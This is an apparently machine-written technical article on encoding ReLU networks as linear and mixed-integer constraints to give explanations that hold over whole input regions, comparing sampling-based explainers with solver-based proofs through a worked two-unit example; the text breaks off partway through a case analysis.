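# Explaining piecewise linear neural networks over continuous input regions by encoding them as constraints

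## Piecewise linear networks and what explanations of single points leave out

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of methods that help people understand why a trained model gives its outputs. Most of the popular methods describe how the model treats a single input, such as one loan application. In a smaller line of work, researchers look for statements that hold for every input in a continuous range, such as every application with an income between two figures. This work concerns piecewise linear neural networks, a very common class whose structure lets users pose questions about infinitely many inputs to existing mathematical software.

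A feedforward classifier takes a list of numbers, the features, and passes them through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation. The unit then applies a fixed function to it, often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero:

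ReLU(a) = max(0, a)

The last layer usually has no ReLU, so it outputs a weighted sum, or score, for each class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Many classifiers then convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which is not piecewise linear. This matters little because softmax doesn't change the order of the scores. Dethise and Canini therefore work with the scores before softmax is applied in *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*.

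### One pattern, one linear function

A ReLU unit is either on and passes its pre-activation along unchanged, or off and outputs zero. Both operations are linear, so the unit's only non-linearity is the switch between them. Strictly, the functions here are affine, since they may include a constant, but the literature mostly calls them linear. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which units are on and which are off when the network processes it.

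Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W1, W2 and W3, and bias vectors b1, b2 and b3. For a given pattern, let D1 be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each first-layer unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off, and let D2 do the same for the second layer. For every input with that pattern, multiplying by D1 and D2 has exactly the effect of the ReLUs, so the output is

y = W3·D2·(W2·D1·(W1·x + b1) + b2) + b3

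Multiplying out gives a single matrix, W3·D2·W2·D1·W1, times x, plus a constant vector. The same argument reduces a network with any number of layers to one linear function. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) derives this for any activation function with finitely many linear pieces, by replacing the function at each unit with the slope and intercept of the piece in use. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 or 0 and the intercept is always 0.

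The same substitution shows where the linear function applies. With the pattern fixed, each unit's pre-activation is a linear function of the input, so the condition that a unit is on is a linear inequality in the features. Within a bounded input domain, the inequalities for all the units together define a linear region. This region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces that contains the straight line between any two of its points. At a face between two regions, some pre-activation equals zero, where on and off give the same output, so the pieces join without a jump.

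Papers define "linear region" differently. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) defines it as the set of inputs that share one activation pattern, which is the definition used here. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) uses "activation region" for that set and "linear region" for a connected area in which the output follows a single linear function. The two can differ. For example, if every unit in some layer is off, many patterns in the earlier layers lead to the same output, so several activation regions merge into one larger area that need not be convex.

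A network with N ReLU units has at most 2^N patterns, since each unit is on or off, but many of these never occur. Serra and colleagues show a network with two inputs and six units that has 20 regions out of a possible 64. Hanin and Rolnick proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the weights, the average number of regions grows roughly like the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, regardless of depth. They also counted regions on two-dimensional slices through the input space of networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. The count started near half the square of the number of units and changed little during training. For 60 units that is about 1,800, compared with 2^60 possible patterns. Because the number of inputs is the exponent, the bound keeps the count manageable mainly for networks with few features or for low-dimensional slices.

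### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network is an invented illustration. It has two features, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

f = h1 + h2 − 0.25

The class is "positive" when the score f is above 0 and "negative" otherwise.

At the point (0.9, 0.5) the first pre-activation is 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4 and the second is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Both units are on, so h1 = h2 = 0.4 and f = 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.55, which puts the point in the positive class.

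With both units on, each ReLU returns its input unchanged, so f = (x1 + x2 − 1) + (x1 − x2) − 0.25 = 2·x1 − 1.25. The x2 terms cancel. This formula is exact at every point of the square where x1 + x2 is at least 1 and x1 is at least x2. Outside that region it can give the wrong sign. At (0.5, 0.9), for example, the second unit is off and the true score is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, but the formula gives −0.25. Readers can easily make this mistake when a linear model is given without its region.

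### What LIME, SHAP and Anchors report

The three best-known methods for explaining single predictions treat the model as a black box. They try inputs and use only the model's outputs, so they work on any model.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. The method perturbs the input, for instance by removing words from a text, and records the model's output on each perturbed version. It then fits a linear model with a limited number of features to these outputs, giving more weight to samples closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest estimating the quality of the fit on the same samples and showing the estimate to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019)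 examined the uncertainty in LIME's fitting step and warned against overlooking it.

In the example network, the explanation depends heavily on the sampling. Suppose a simplified LIME draws raw feature values evenly from the whole square and weights them equally. With enough samples, the best-fitting linear model is x1 − 5/12. Its coefficient on x1 is 1, half the exact slope of 2 at (0.9, 0.5). A much narrower neighbourhood would recover the slope of 2, because all the samples with non-negligible weight would fall in one linear region. The user has to choose the width and can't tell from the coefficients where they stop applying.

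*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which divides among the features the difference between the model's output at a given input and its average output. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. The features are revealed one at a time, and each feature's share is the change in expected output when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders.

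In the example, with both features spread evenly and independently over [0, 1], the average score is about 0.083. Learning that x1 = 0.9 raises the expected score to 0.56, and then learning that x2 = 0.5 lowers it to 0.55. In the other order, learning that x2 = 0.5 lowers the expected score to 0, and then learning that x1 = 0.9 raises it to 0.55. Averaging each feature's effect over the two orders gives SHAP values of about 0.513 for x1 and −0.047 for x2. These values correctly measure departures from the average score, but no slope can be read off them. The exact slope in x2 at this point is zero, although its SHAP value is not.

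An exact calculation is possible with two features, but each further feature doubles the number of subsets to consider, and the expectations are taken over the data distribution. Lundberg and Lee call exact computation challenging and offer approximations, including sampling methods and Kernel SHAP, a weighted regression that needs fewer model evaluations.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with a rule instead of numbers. The rule, called an anchor, is a set of conditions that the input meets and under which the model's prediction almost always stays the same. The rule's precision is the share of perturbed inputs satisfying it that get the same prediction, and this must reach a threshold, which they set at 0.95. The search starts from an empty rule that covers everything and adds conditions, which gradually lowers the rule's coverage and raises its precision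 (*MAnchors*, 2025). The precision cannot be computed exactly in general, as *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) also notes, so the algorithm estimates it from samples and keeps drawing until it is confident enough. The resulting rule meets the precision threshold with high probability.

An anchor at least comes with a stated range, which is useful in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who applied an explanation of one case to new cases, on three tabular datasets with three models each. Users who applied LIME's linear model to every new case, however distant, predicted the model's output correctly between 65.7% and 81.0% of the time. Users who applied anchors only where the rule held were right between 93.4% and 99.7% of the time. But the average anchor applied to only between 1.1% and 28.6% of the test cases. In two of the nine combinations of dataset and model, the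 average precision fell slightly short of 95%, perhaps because the samples used to find the rules came from a different portion of the data.

### What a finite sample cannot establish

With evenly spread inputs, the rule "if x1 is at least 0.6, the class is positive" qualifies as an anchor for (0.9, 0.5), because its precision is about 98.3%, well above the threshold. But the rule doesn't hold for every input it covers. It fails at (0.61, 0.5), where both units are on and f = 2·0.61 − 1.25 = −0.03. The exceptions form a sliver at the rule's lower limit on x1, 0.025 wide and on average 0.275 tall, which is about 1.7% of the area the rule covers. A hundred random draws from the area covered by the rule would miss the sliver about 18% of the time.

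More draws make a miss less likely. If exceptions make up a fraction p of the distribution, n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. After n draws without an exception, one can say with 95% confidence that p is below roughly 3/n, but never that p is zero. The bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the draws. Inputs that are rare there may be common once the model is in use, or an adversary may seek them out.

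Outputs at finitely many points do not determine how a piecewise linear network behaves between them. The expression ReLU(x1 − a) − 2·ReLU(x1 − a − w) + ReLU(x1 − a − 2w) is zero everywhere except for a spike between x1 = a and x1 = a + 2w. Any finite set of samples leaves gaps between its values of x1, and a and w can be chosen so that the spike fits inside one of them. Adding the spike to the network's output with a large enough weight produces a new network that agrees with the old one at every sampled point but gives a different class somewhere in the gap.

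A single sampled counterexample refutes a universal claim, so sampling can find errors with little computation. Samples can also help prove such a claim when combined with another fact, such as a proven limit on how steeply the output can change. That fact has to come from the network's weights, which a black-box explainer does not use.

### Two meanings of "explanation"

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022), a survey of explanations with formal guarantees, classes LIME and SHAP as feature attribution methods and Anchors as a feature selection method. The same distinction applies to methods that don't use sampling.

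In the first sense, an explanation is a set of feature weights. For an exact linear model, a weight describes how the output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. In the second sense, an explanation is a sufficient condition, meaning a set of facts about the input that guarantees the output whatever else varies. Marques-Silva requires this guarantee to hold at every point of the feature space. One of his objections to sampled explanations is that they can fail this requirement, and he cites an explanation that fits both an approved loan application and a declined one.

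The two meanings are easy to confuse, and the example network shows why they should be kept separate. At (0.6, 0.5) both units are on, so the exact weights are 2 for x1 and 0 for x2. The score is −0.05 and the class is negative. With x1 fixed at 0.6, moving x2 to either 0 or 1 raises the score to 0.35 and changes the class. So the zero weight doesn't mean that x2 is irrelevant or that x1 = 0.6 guarantees the negative class. The weight is exact within its linear region, but it doesn't describe how the score changes once x2 crosses into another region.

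### Linear constraints and the programs that solve them

Linear programming (LP) looks for real values that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, usually while maximizing or minimizing a linear quantity. The list is feasible if some values satisfy all of it, and infeasible if none do. With both features between 0 and 1, the constraints x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 and x1 ≤ 0.6 are feasible, since (0.6, 0.9) meets them. If the limit on x1 is lowered to 0.4, they become infeasible, because the sum can't exceed 1.4. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) also allows variables that must be whole numbers, including variables restricted to 0 or 1, which can represent a switch. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) accepts arithmetic statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", and usually calls them satisfiable or unsatisfiable rather than feasible or infeasible. Marques-Silva notes that MILP and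 SMT solvers solve their problems exactly, given enough time. To check a claim about a region, a user asks the solver for a counterexample, which is an input in the region that breaks the claim.

A ReLU network can be written exactly as linear constraints with one 0/1 variable for each unit. If a solver shows that no input in a continuous region can satisfy those constraints while violating a claim, the claim holds at every point in the region.

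## Writing a network as linear constraints

An encoding of a network is a system of constraints whose solutions correspond exactly to the network's input-output pairs. If the constraints rule out a pair that the network does produce, a solver may miss a real counterexample and give the user a false guarantee. The solver may also report a counterexample that doesn't exist if the constraints allow a pair that the network never produces. Each weighted sum in the network is already a linear equation, so only the ReLU needs special treatment.

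In the formulas below, a is a unit's pre-activation, h is its output, and z is its indicator variable, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off.

### Two cases joined by "or"

The most direct encoding writes down both cases of the ReLU:

(a ≥ 0 and h = a) or (a ≤ 0 and h = 0)

Any pair with h = max(0, a) satisfies the left bracket if a is at least 0 and the right bracket if a is negative. Conversely, any pair that satisfies either bracket has h = max(0, a). At a = 0, both brackets hold and give the same output. So the solutions are exactly the unit's input-output pairs.

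SMT solvers accept disjunctions ("or") directly. A solver picks a case for one unit, adds its linear constraints, moves on to the next unit, and backtracks when the constraints become infeasible. With N units, it may have to try up to 2^N combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found that solvers ran into this worst case in practice, which made the plain disjunction usable only for very small networks. Their solver, also called Reluplex, keeps two variables for each unit, a and h, and the condition h = max(0, a). During the search, it lets pairs violate this condition and repairs them one at a time, only occasionally splitting a unit into its two cases. They used it to prove properties of prototype networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs.

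A second solver from the same year, Planet, chooses the cases explicitly. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) describes how one component assigns cases to units while another checks each partial assignment against a linear approximation of the whole network. If the approximation is infeasible under a partial assignment, Planet discards every combination that extends it. Both tools are now obsolete as software, but *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the paired variables for convolutional networks.

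### A slack variable and two implications

MILP solvers don't accept "or" between constraints, so a 0/1 variable has to carry the choice. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, split the pre-activation into a positive part, which is the output h, and a negative part s, the slack:

a = h − s

h ≥ 0, s ≥ 0

if z = 1 then s ≤ 0

if z = 0 then h ≤ 0

Their paper uses the opposite convention for z, where 1 means off. Both conventions are common, so readers need to check which one each paper uses before combining formulas.

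The encoding correctly represents h = max(0, a) for both values of z. If z = 1, then s ≥ 0 and s ≤ 0, so s = 0 and h = a. Since h ≥ 0, the pre-activation a is also at least 0, and h = max(0, a). If z = 0, the same argument gives h = 0 and a = −s ≤ 0, so again h = max(0, a). Conversely, every pair with h = max(0, a) satisfies the constraints, with z = 1 and s = 0 when a ≥ 0, and z = 0 and s = −a otherwise.

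The implications are needed because, without them, the solver could add the same positive amount to h and s and still satisfy the equation. For a = 0.4, the correct values are h = 0.4 and s = 0, but h = 0.9 and s = 0.5 would also pass. Minimizing h + s would remove the surplus, but Fischetti and Jo warn that this changes the problem, since the solver would then also favour inputs with small pre-activations.

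The sign conditions are just as necessary, but they are easy to leave out. Dethise and Canini write the slack with the opposite sign, as h = a − s, and print only the conditions "if z = 1 then s = 0" and "if z = 0 then h = 0". To describe a ReLU, the encoding also needs h ≥ 0 and s ≤ 0. They clearly intend these conditions, because they describe an active unit as one with a non-negative input, and the regions they extract later include the corresponding inequalities.

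In the example network at (0.5, 0.9), the pre-activations are 0.4 and −0.4 and the true score is 0.15. Under the printed constraints, a solver can set the second unit to on, which gives h2 = −0.4 and a score of 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.25 = −0.25. The condition h ≥ 0 excludes this. The solver can also set both units to off, with h1 = 0 and s1 = 0.4, which again gives −0.25. The condition s ≤ 0 excludes that. Without the two conditions, all four activation patterns are feasible at every input. The constraints still allow every input-output pair of the real network, so whatever the solver proves is true, but it can also return counterexamples and activation patterns that the network never produces.

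*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) uses the slack form, with its sign conditions written out, partly because modern MILP solvers accept the implications directly. Users then don't have to supply numerical bounds, but the solver still requires them internally, and Fischetti and Jo found that solver-computed bounds can be rather inaccurate.

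### Bounds in place of implications

Suppose a lies between L and U for every input in the analysis region, with L below 0 and U above 0. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode the unit without slack or implications:

h ≥ a

h ≥ 0

h ≤ a − L·(1 − z)

h ≤ U·z

z is 0 or 1

Optimizers call this the big-M form, after the large constants (here −L and U) that switch a constraint off when it shouldn't apply. Replacing the two implications in the slack form with s ≤ −L·(1 − z) and h ≤ U·z, then substituting s = h − a, gives the lines above.

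With z = 0, the fourth line and h ≥ 0 give h = 0, and the first line then gives a ≤ 0. With z = 1, the first and third lines give h = a, and h ≥ 0 then gives a ≥ 0. In both cases h = max(0, a). This half of the proof doesn't depend on L and U being true bounds, but the other half does. For a real pair with the unit off, the third line requires 0 ≤ a − L, so a must be at least L. For a real pair with the unit on, the fourth line requires a to be at most U. A wrong bound therefore can't add false pairs to the solutions but can delete real ones, which is the more dangerous error.

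If L is 0 or more, the unit is always on in the region, and the single equation h = a replaces all five lines. If U is 0 or less, the unit is always off, and h = 0 replaces them. Neither case needs an indicator variable, which can make the problem much smaller. One of the digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues studied has 48,064 ReLUs. When each pixel could change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, an average of about 312 ReLUs could not be proved always on or always off. That network was trained to be robust, and other networks had a much larger share of undecided units. *EnerGNN* (2026) still uses the same constraints and shortcut.

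Several earlier encodings used one constant, the larger of −L and U, in both places. This is valid but inefficient. When Tjeng and colleagues did the same in their program, the mean time to check one image rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds, most of it spent computing the bounds.

### From one unit to the whole network

In all three encodings, each unit gets its own variables, and the outputs of one layer enter the weighted sums of the next. The last layer adds one linear equation per score.

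Once the input is fixed, so are the first layer's pre-activations, and by the proofs above its outputs can only be the ones the network computes. Those outputs determine the second layer's pre-activations, and so on to the scores. Fischetti and Jo note that the z variables are also unique, except where a pre-activation is exactly zero and either value gives the same output. Conversely, running the network on any input in the region produces values that satisfy every constraint. So if a solver finds no solution before the user has added a claim to check, the region is empty or the constraints contain a mistake.

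In the example network, x1 + x2 − 1 and x1 − x2 both range from −1 to 1 over the unit square. With L = −1 and U = 1, the complete system is:

0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

h1 ≥ x1 + x2 − 1, h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≤ x1 + x2 − z1, h1 ≤ z1

h2 ≥ x1 − x2, h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 1 − z2, h2 ≤ z2

z1 and z2 are each 0 or 1

f = h1 + h2 − 0.25

At (0.5, 0.9), the constraint h1 ≥ 0.4 rules out z1 = 0. Setting z1 = 1 gives h1 ≤ 0.4, so h1 = 0.4. For the second unit, z2 = 1 would require h2 ≤ −0.4, which contradicts h2 ≥ 0. So z2 = 0 and h2 = 0, which gives f = 0.15, the true score.

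### How a bound that is too tight proves something false

Suppose someone enters −0.5 instead of −1 as the lower bound for the first unit. The third constraint on h1 becomes h1 ≤ x1 + x2 − 1 + 0.5·(1 − z1). If z1 = 0, h1 is at most x1 + x2 − 0.5, and since h1 can't be negative, x1 + x2 must be at least 0.5. If z1 = 1, the sum must be at least 1. The system therefore excludes every input with x1 + x2 below 0.5, which is an eighth of the square.

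The claim that the class is negative whenever x1 ≤ 0.35 and x2 ≤ 0.5 is false, because at (0.35, 0) the first unit is off, the second outputs 0.35, and the score is 0.10. But (0.35, 0) is one of the deleted inputs. For the remaining inputs in the region, x2 is at least 0.15, so x1 − x2 is at most 0.2 and the score is at most −0.05. A solver searching for a positive score would correctly report that the system is infeasible, and the user would wrongly conclude that the claim holds everywhere.

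The solver's answer does not reveal an incorrect bound. One precaution is to run the network on some inputs and substitute the values into the constraints, since any violation means a bound is wrong. This checks only a sample of inputs, so the bounds still need a proof, for which simple interval arithmetic is enough. Reusing old bounds is a more ordinary way to make the same mistake. Bounds computed for a small region around one loan applicant are valid there, but they may wrongly exclude inputs when copied into a query about another applicant.

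A loose bound keeps the encoding exact but slows the solver down. Extremely loose bounds also cause a numerical problem, because solvers use floating-point arithmetic and accept a z that is only nearly a whole number. For example, if U is a million and the solver accepts z = 0.000001 as 0, the constraint h ≤ U·z allows a unit that is supposedly off to output 1.

### Encoding "the output is not class c"

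To check a prediction of class c, the user adds its opposite, which is that at least one rival scores as high as c or higher:

(score of c ≤ score of rival 1) or (score of c ≤ score of rival 2) or ...

The constraints on the rivals are joined by "or" because a single rival can stop the network from predicting class c. If class c scores 0.4 and its two rivals score 0.6 and 0.1, the network doesn't predict c, although c beats the second rival. An encoding that required every rival to score at least as high as c would exclude this input, and so could again allow a false claim to be proved.

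SMT solvers take the disjunction directly. For MILP solvers, Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha (2025), in *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability*, introduce a 0/1 variable q for each rival and require that at least one q equals 1. For a rival j they add:

(score of c) − (score of j) ≤ (U of c − L of j)·(1 − q of j)

U of c is an upper bound on the score of c, and L of j is a lower bound on the score of j. When q = 1, the right side is 0, so the rival must score at least as high as c. When q = 0, the constraint holds automatically if the bounds are valid. A rival whose upper bound is below the lower bound for c can't win anywhere in the region, so the user can leave it out. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) also uses one 0/1 variable per rival. The example network has a single score, so "not positive" means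 f ≤ 0.

In this encoding, a tie counts against class c. If the deployed software resolves ties in favour of c, the solver may reject a claim that is true in practice, but it won't accept a false one.

The constraints can omit the final softmax because it preserves the order of the scores. It divides exp(o), which increases with the score o, by a sum that is the same for all classes. Claims about the ratio of two probabilities can therefore also be written as linear constraints on the scores. For example, one class is at least twice as probable as another exactly when its score is higher by at least ln 2, about 0.69.

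A claim about the size of a probability is harder to encode. With two classes, "the probability of c is at least 0.9" means that c's score exceeds the other by at least ln 9, about 2.2, which is a linear constraint. With K classes, the condition involves a sum of exponentials. Showing that c's score exceeds every other score by at least ln(9·(K − 1)) still proves the claim, but this condition is stronger than necessary, so it will fail for some regions where the claim is true.

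### Which layers have an exact encoding

Each output of a convolution is a weighted sum over a small window of inputs, with the same weights in every window. Ehlers notes that a verifier can therefore treat a convolution as an ordinary set of linear units. Tjeng and colleagues also count average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks as linear. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. During training these come from the current batch of data, but at inference they are stored constants, so the layer is linear and can be merged with a neighbouring linear layer.

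Leaky ReLU multiplies negative pre-activations by a small constant c instead of setting them to zero. For a pre-activation a, it equals c·a + (1 − c)·ReLU(a), so it needs only the ReLU encoding and one linear term, with no new proof.

Max-pooling outputs the largest of several values y1, ..., yt. To encode the output h, Tjeng and colleagues give each value a 0/1 variable and require exactly one of these variables to equal 1, which selects a value. They require h to be at least every value and at most the selected one, so h must equal the maximum. The upper limits for the other values include a constant large enough that those limits have no effect. Max-pooling can also be built from ReLUs, since max(y1, y2) = y2 + ReLU(y1 − y2), and applying this step twice gives the maximum of three values. Ehlers built direct support for max-pooling into Planet to avoid the many extra units this creates.

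Smooth functions have no exact encoding of this kind. GELU, a common replacement for ReLU in language models, multiplies its input a by the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. Its graph is curved, so finitely many linear pieces can't reproduce it. Attention, the central operation of transformers, multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and a product of two variables is not linear. It also applies a softmax in the middle of the network, where the values matter and not only their order.

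Replacing the curve with a piecewise linear function lets the network be encoded, but it can change the predicted class. Suppose the two units in the example network used GELU, and someone encoded them as ReLUs because the curves look alike. At (0.7, 0.5), both pre-activations are 0.2. The ReLU version outputs 0.15, which puts the point in the positive class, but the GELU network outputs about −0.02. An exact proof that the ReLU version classifies this point as positive would therefore not hold for the GELU network.

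For a proof to be valid, the encoding must allow for the error. GELU is never above ReLU and never more than 0.17 below it, so one can require each h to lie between ReLU(a) − 0.17 and ReLU(a). The solutions then include every pair the GELU network produces, so any claim the solver proves is true of that network. They also include pairs the network never produces, so the encoding is sound but no longer complete. At (0.75, 0.5), for example, the GELU score is about 0.05, but the constraints allow anything from −0.09 to 0.25, so they can't establish the positive class. More linear pieces would narrow the gap but require more indicator variables, and in a deep network the errors of early layers pass through all the later ones.

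*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) places linear upper and lower bounds on the dot products in attention, and tightens these bounds using known results on bounding ReLUs.

### Does the choice of encoding matter?

Carvalho and colleagues compared the slack form and the big-M form for one kind of explanation, a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. They counted the size of the full system, including the constraints for "not class c". For a network with n inputs, H hidden units and K classes:

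| | Slack form | Big-M form |
|---|---|---|
| Real variables | n + K + 2H | n + K + H |
| 0/1 variables | K − 1 + H | K − 1 + H |
| Constraints | n + 2K + 5H | n + 2K + 4H |

For a network with 13 inputs, 40 hidden units and two classes, the slack form has 95 real variables and 217 constraints, while the big-M form has 55 real variables and 177 constraints. Both also have 41 variables restricted to 0 or 1.

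They then trained networks with two hidden layers of 20 units on 12 tabular datasets and explained every instance. Building the constraints, including the search for bounds, was faster on average with the big-M form on 11 of the 12 datasets. The largest gain was 18%, on a heart disease dataset, where construction took 3.06 seconds instead of 3.76. On the remaining dataset, spect, the big-M form took 19% longer. Computing an explanation took a similar time with both forms, and the slack form had the lower average on seven datasets. The big-M form reduced the total time for construction and explanation by at most 16%, again on the heart disease data.

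That total counts one construction and one average explanation, but a user builds the constraints once and may then explain many predictions. At 0.41 seconds each, a hundred explanations of the heart disease network take 41 seconds, so the 0.7 seconds saved on construction hardly matter. In a further test on voting records, the big-M form did speed up the explanations themselves, by 8% to 41% for networks with one hidden layer, but not for networks with two.

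Carvalho and colleagues call the similar explanation times surprising, but the algebra above suggests a reason for them. Once the solver turns the implications into inequalities and eliminates s, the two systems are the same. They also have the same number of 0/1 variables from the start, and search time depends mainly on that number.

The type of solver made a larger difference in the experiments of Ignatiev and colleagues, who gave the slack form to MILP and SMT solvers. On images of handwritten digits, the MILP solver took about 53 seconds on average to find a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the prediction, while the SMT solvers didn't explain a single image within an hour. On small tabular datasets, SMT was sometimes faster, but it timed out on some datasets that the MILP solver completed. The SMT solvers were general-purpose and lacked the special treatment of ReLUs that Reluplex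 introduced.

### Stronger formulations

A solver can solve one exact encoding faster than another. A MILP solver usually begins by letting each z take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If this relaxed problem is infeasible, the solver is done. Otherwise, it splits the problem in two, with some z fixed to 0 in one part and to 1 in the other, and repeats the process on each. An encoding needs less splitting when its relaxed problem has fewer false solutions.

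The big-M form is loose in this respect. In the example network at (1, 0), the first pre-activation and the true output h1 are both 0. With z1 = 0.5, the constraints h1 ≤ x1 + x2 − z1 and h1 ≤ z1 both allow h1 = 0.5. The extra constraint h1 ≤ x2 removes this false solution. It holds for every true input-output pair, because x1 + x2 − 1 never exceeds x2 when x1 is at most 1. The big-M form lacks this constraint because it uses only the range of the weighted sum, not the individual inputs that produced it.

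Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, derived the complete set of such constraints for a ReLU whose inputs each have a known range. Together they give the tightest possible relaxation of a single unit, though not necessarily of the whole network. Their number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but finding one that the current relaxed solution violates takes time proportional to the number of inputs, so the solver can add them as needed. On verification problems for digit classifiers, adding constraints this way cut solution times by orders of magnitude.

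Even so, *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes big-M as still the most popular approach, and *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes this to its simplicity. Some newer work keeps the form of the constraints but rewrites the network as an equivalent one that needs smaller constants or fewer 0/1 variables. Research on explanations also still uses the slack form with implications, for example in *Slice and Explain* (2026). *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead separates encoding the network from reasoning about it, so researchers can improve either without rebuilding the other.

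## Why one infeasible system speaks for every point of a region

An encoding is a finite list of constraints, while a region contains infinitely many points. The argument that connects them has four premises:

1. The solutions of the encoding are exactly the network's input-output pairs.
2. The region's constraints hold at every input that the claim covers.
3. Another constraint expresses the opposite of the claim, so every violation satisfies it.
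4. The solver is right when it reports that all these constraints together are infeasible.

If some point in the region violated the claim, running the network on it would produce a value for every unit, and those values would satisfy the encoding, the region's constraints and the negation of the claim. The combined system would then have a solution, but the solver found that it has none. This argument applies to any point in the region, so none of them violates the claim and nobody has to check them one by one.

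The reasoning also works in reverse. "Every input in the region satisfies the claim" is false exactly when some input lies in the region and breaks the claim. It is therefore true exactly when this system is infeasible:

(region) and (network) and (not claim)

Carvalho and colleagues rely on the general form of this rule, which is that F implies G exactly when "F and not G" is unsatisfiable. If the system has a solution, the solver returns an input that violates the claim, and the user can confirm the violation by running the network on that input.

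If the region is empty, the system is infeasible for any claim, so a solver would "prove" both that the class is positive and that it is negative. A user could create an empty region by asking about x1 ≥ 0.6 and mistyping a second limit as x1 ≤ 0.5. Solving the region's constraints on their own first would expose the mistake.

### Farkas' lemma: a finite reason for infeasibility

Take a list of linear inequalities, multiply each by a non-negative number and add them up. Every solution of the list also satisfies the sum. If all the variables cancel and the sum reads 0 ≤ −1, the list has no solution. Farkas' lemma guarantees that this method never fails: whenever a finite list of linear inequalities is infeasible, some choice of multipliers produces a contradiction of this kind. In symbols, the system Ax ≤ b is infeasible exactly when there is a vector y with

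y ≥ 0, yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0

The vector y is a certificate with one number per constraint, and anyone can check it by multiplying and adding, without knowing how the solver found it.

In the example network, fix x1 at 0.9 and let x2 take any value from 0 to 1. The claim is that the class is positive, so its opposite is f ≤ 0. The encoding includes these two inequalities:

h1 ≥ x1 + x2 − 1

h2 ≥ x1 − x2

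Adding the two inequalities gives h1 + h2 ≥ 2·x1 − 1 = 0.8. Since f = h1 + h2 − 0.25, the score is at least 0.55, which contradicts f ≤ 0. The multipliers are 1 for each of the two inequalities, 2 for the equation x1 = 0.9, and 1 each for the definition of f and the constraint f ≤ 0.

The result holds for every value of x2 because x2 cancels in the sum. A million sampled values of x2 would all give scores between 0.55 and 0.65, and the conclusion drawn from them would happen to be correct. But the samples would give the same scores if the network also contained a narrow negative spike between two of them. The certificate would then fail, because the spike would add terms to the equation for f and the multipliers would no longer produce a contradiction.

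The same sum proves more than the user asked for. With x1 left free, it gives f ≥ 2·x1 − 1.25 over the whole square, so the class is positive whenever x1 is above 0.625. The bound holds everywhere because ReLU(a) is never below a, and it equals the score only where both units are on. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik et al., 2025) uses interpolants computed from such certificates to widen explanations.

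### Combining certificates across on and off states

That proof didn't need the indicator variables. Proving that a score stays low is usually harder, because the upper limits on h depend on whether the unit is on.

Consider the claim that the class is negative whenever x1 ≤ 0.2. LP and MILP solvers don't accept strict inequalities, so the user enters the opposite as f ≥ 0 instead of f > 0. This makes the claim slightly stronger than necessary. Using the full system from the previous section, with bounds of −1 and 1, suppose the solver first lets z1 and z2 take fractional values. It finds a false solution at (0.2, 0.5), with z1, z2, h1 and h2 all equal to 0.35 and a score of 0.45. The real score at that point is −0.25. Since the relaxed system is feasible, no Farkas certificate exists for it, and the solver has to split it into cases:

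| First unit | Second unit | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | h1 ≤ 0, h2 ≤ 0 | f ≤ −0.25 |
| off | on | h1 ≤ 0, h2 ≤ x1 − x2, x1 ≤ 0.2, x2 ≥ 0 | f ≤ −0.05 |
| on | off | h1 ≤ x1 + x2 − 1, h2 ≤ 0, x1 ≤ 0.2, x2 ≤ 1 | f ≤ −0.05 |
| on | on | h1 ≤ x1 + x2 − 1, h2 ≤ x1 − x2, x1 ≤ 0.2 (twice) | f ≤ −0.85 |

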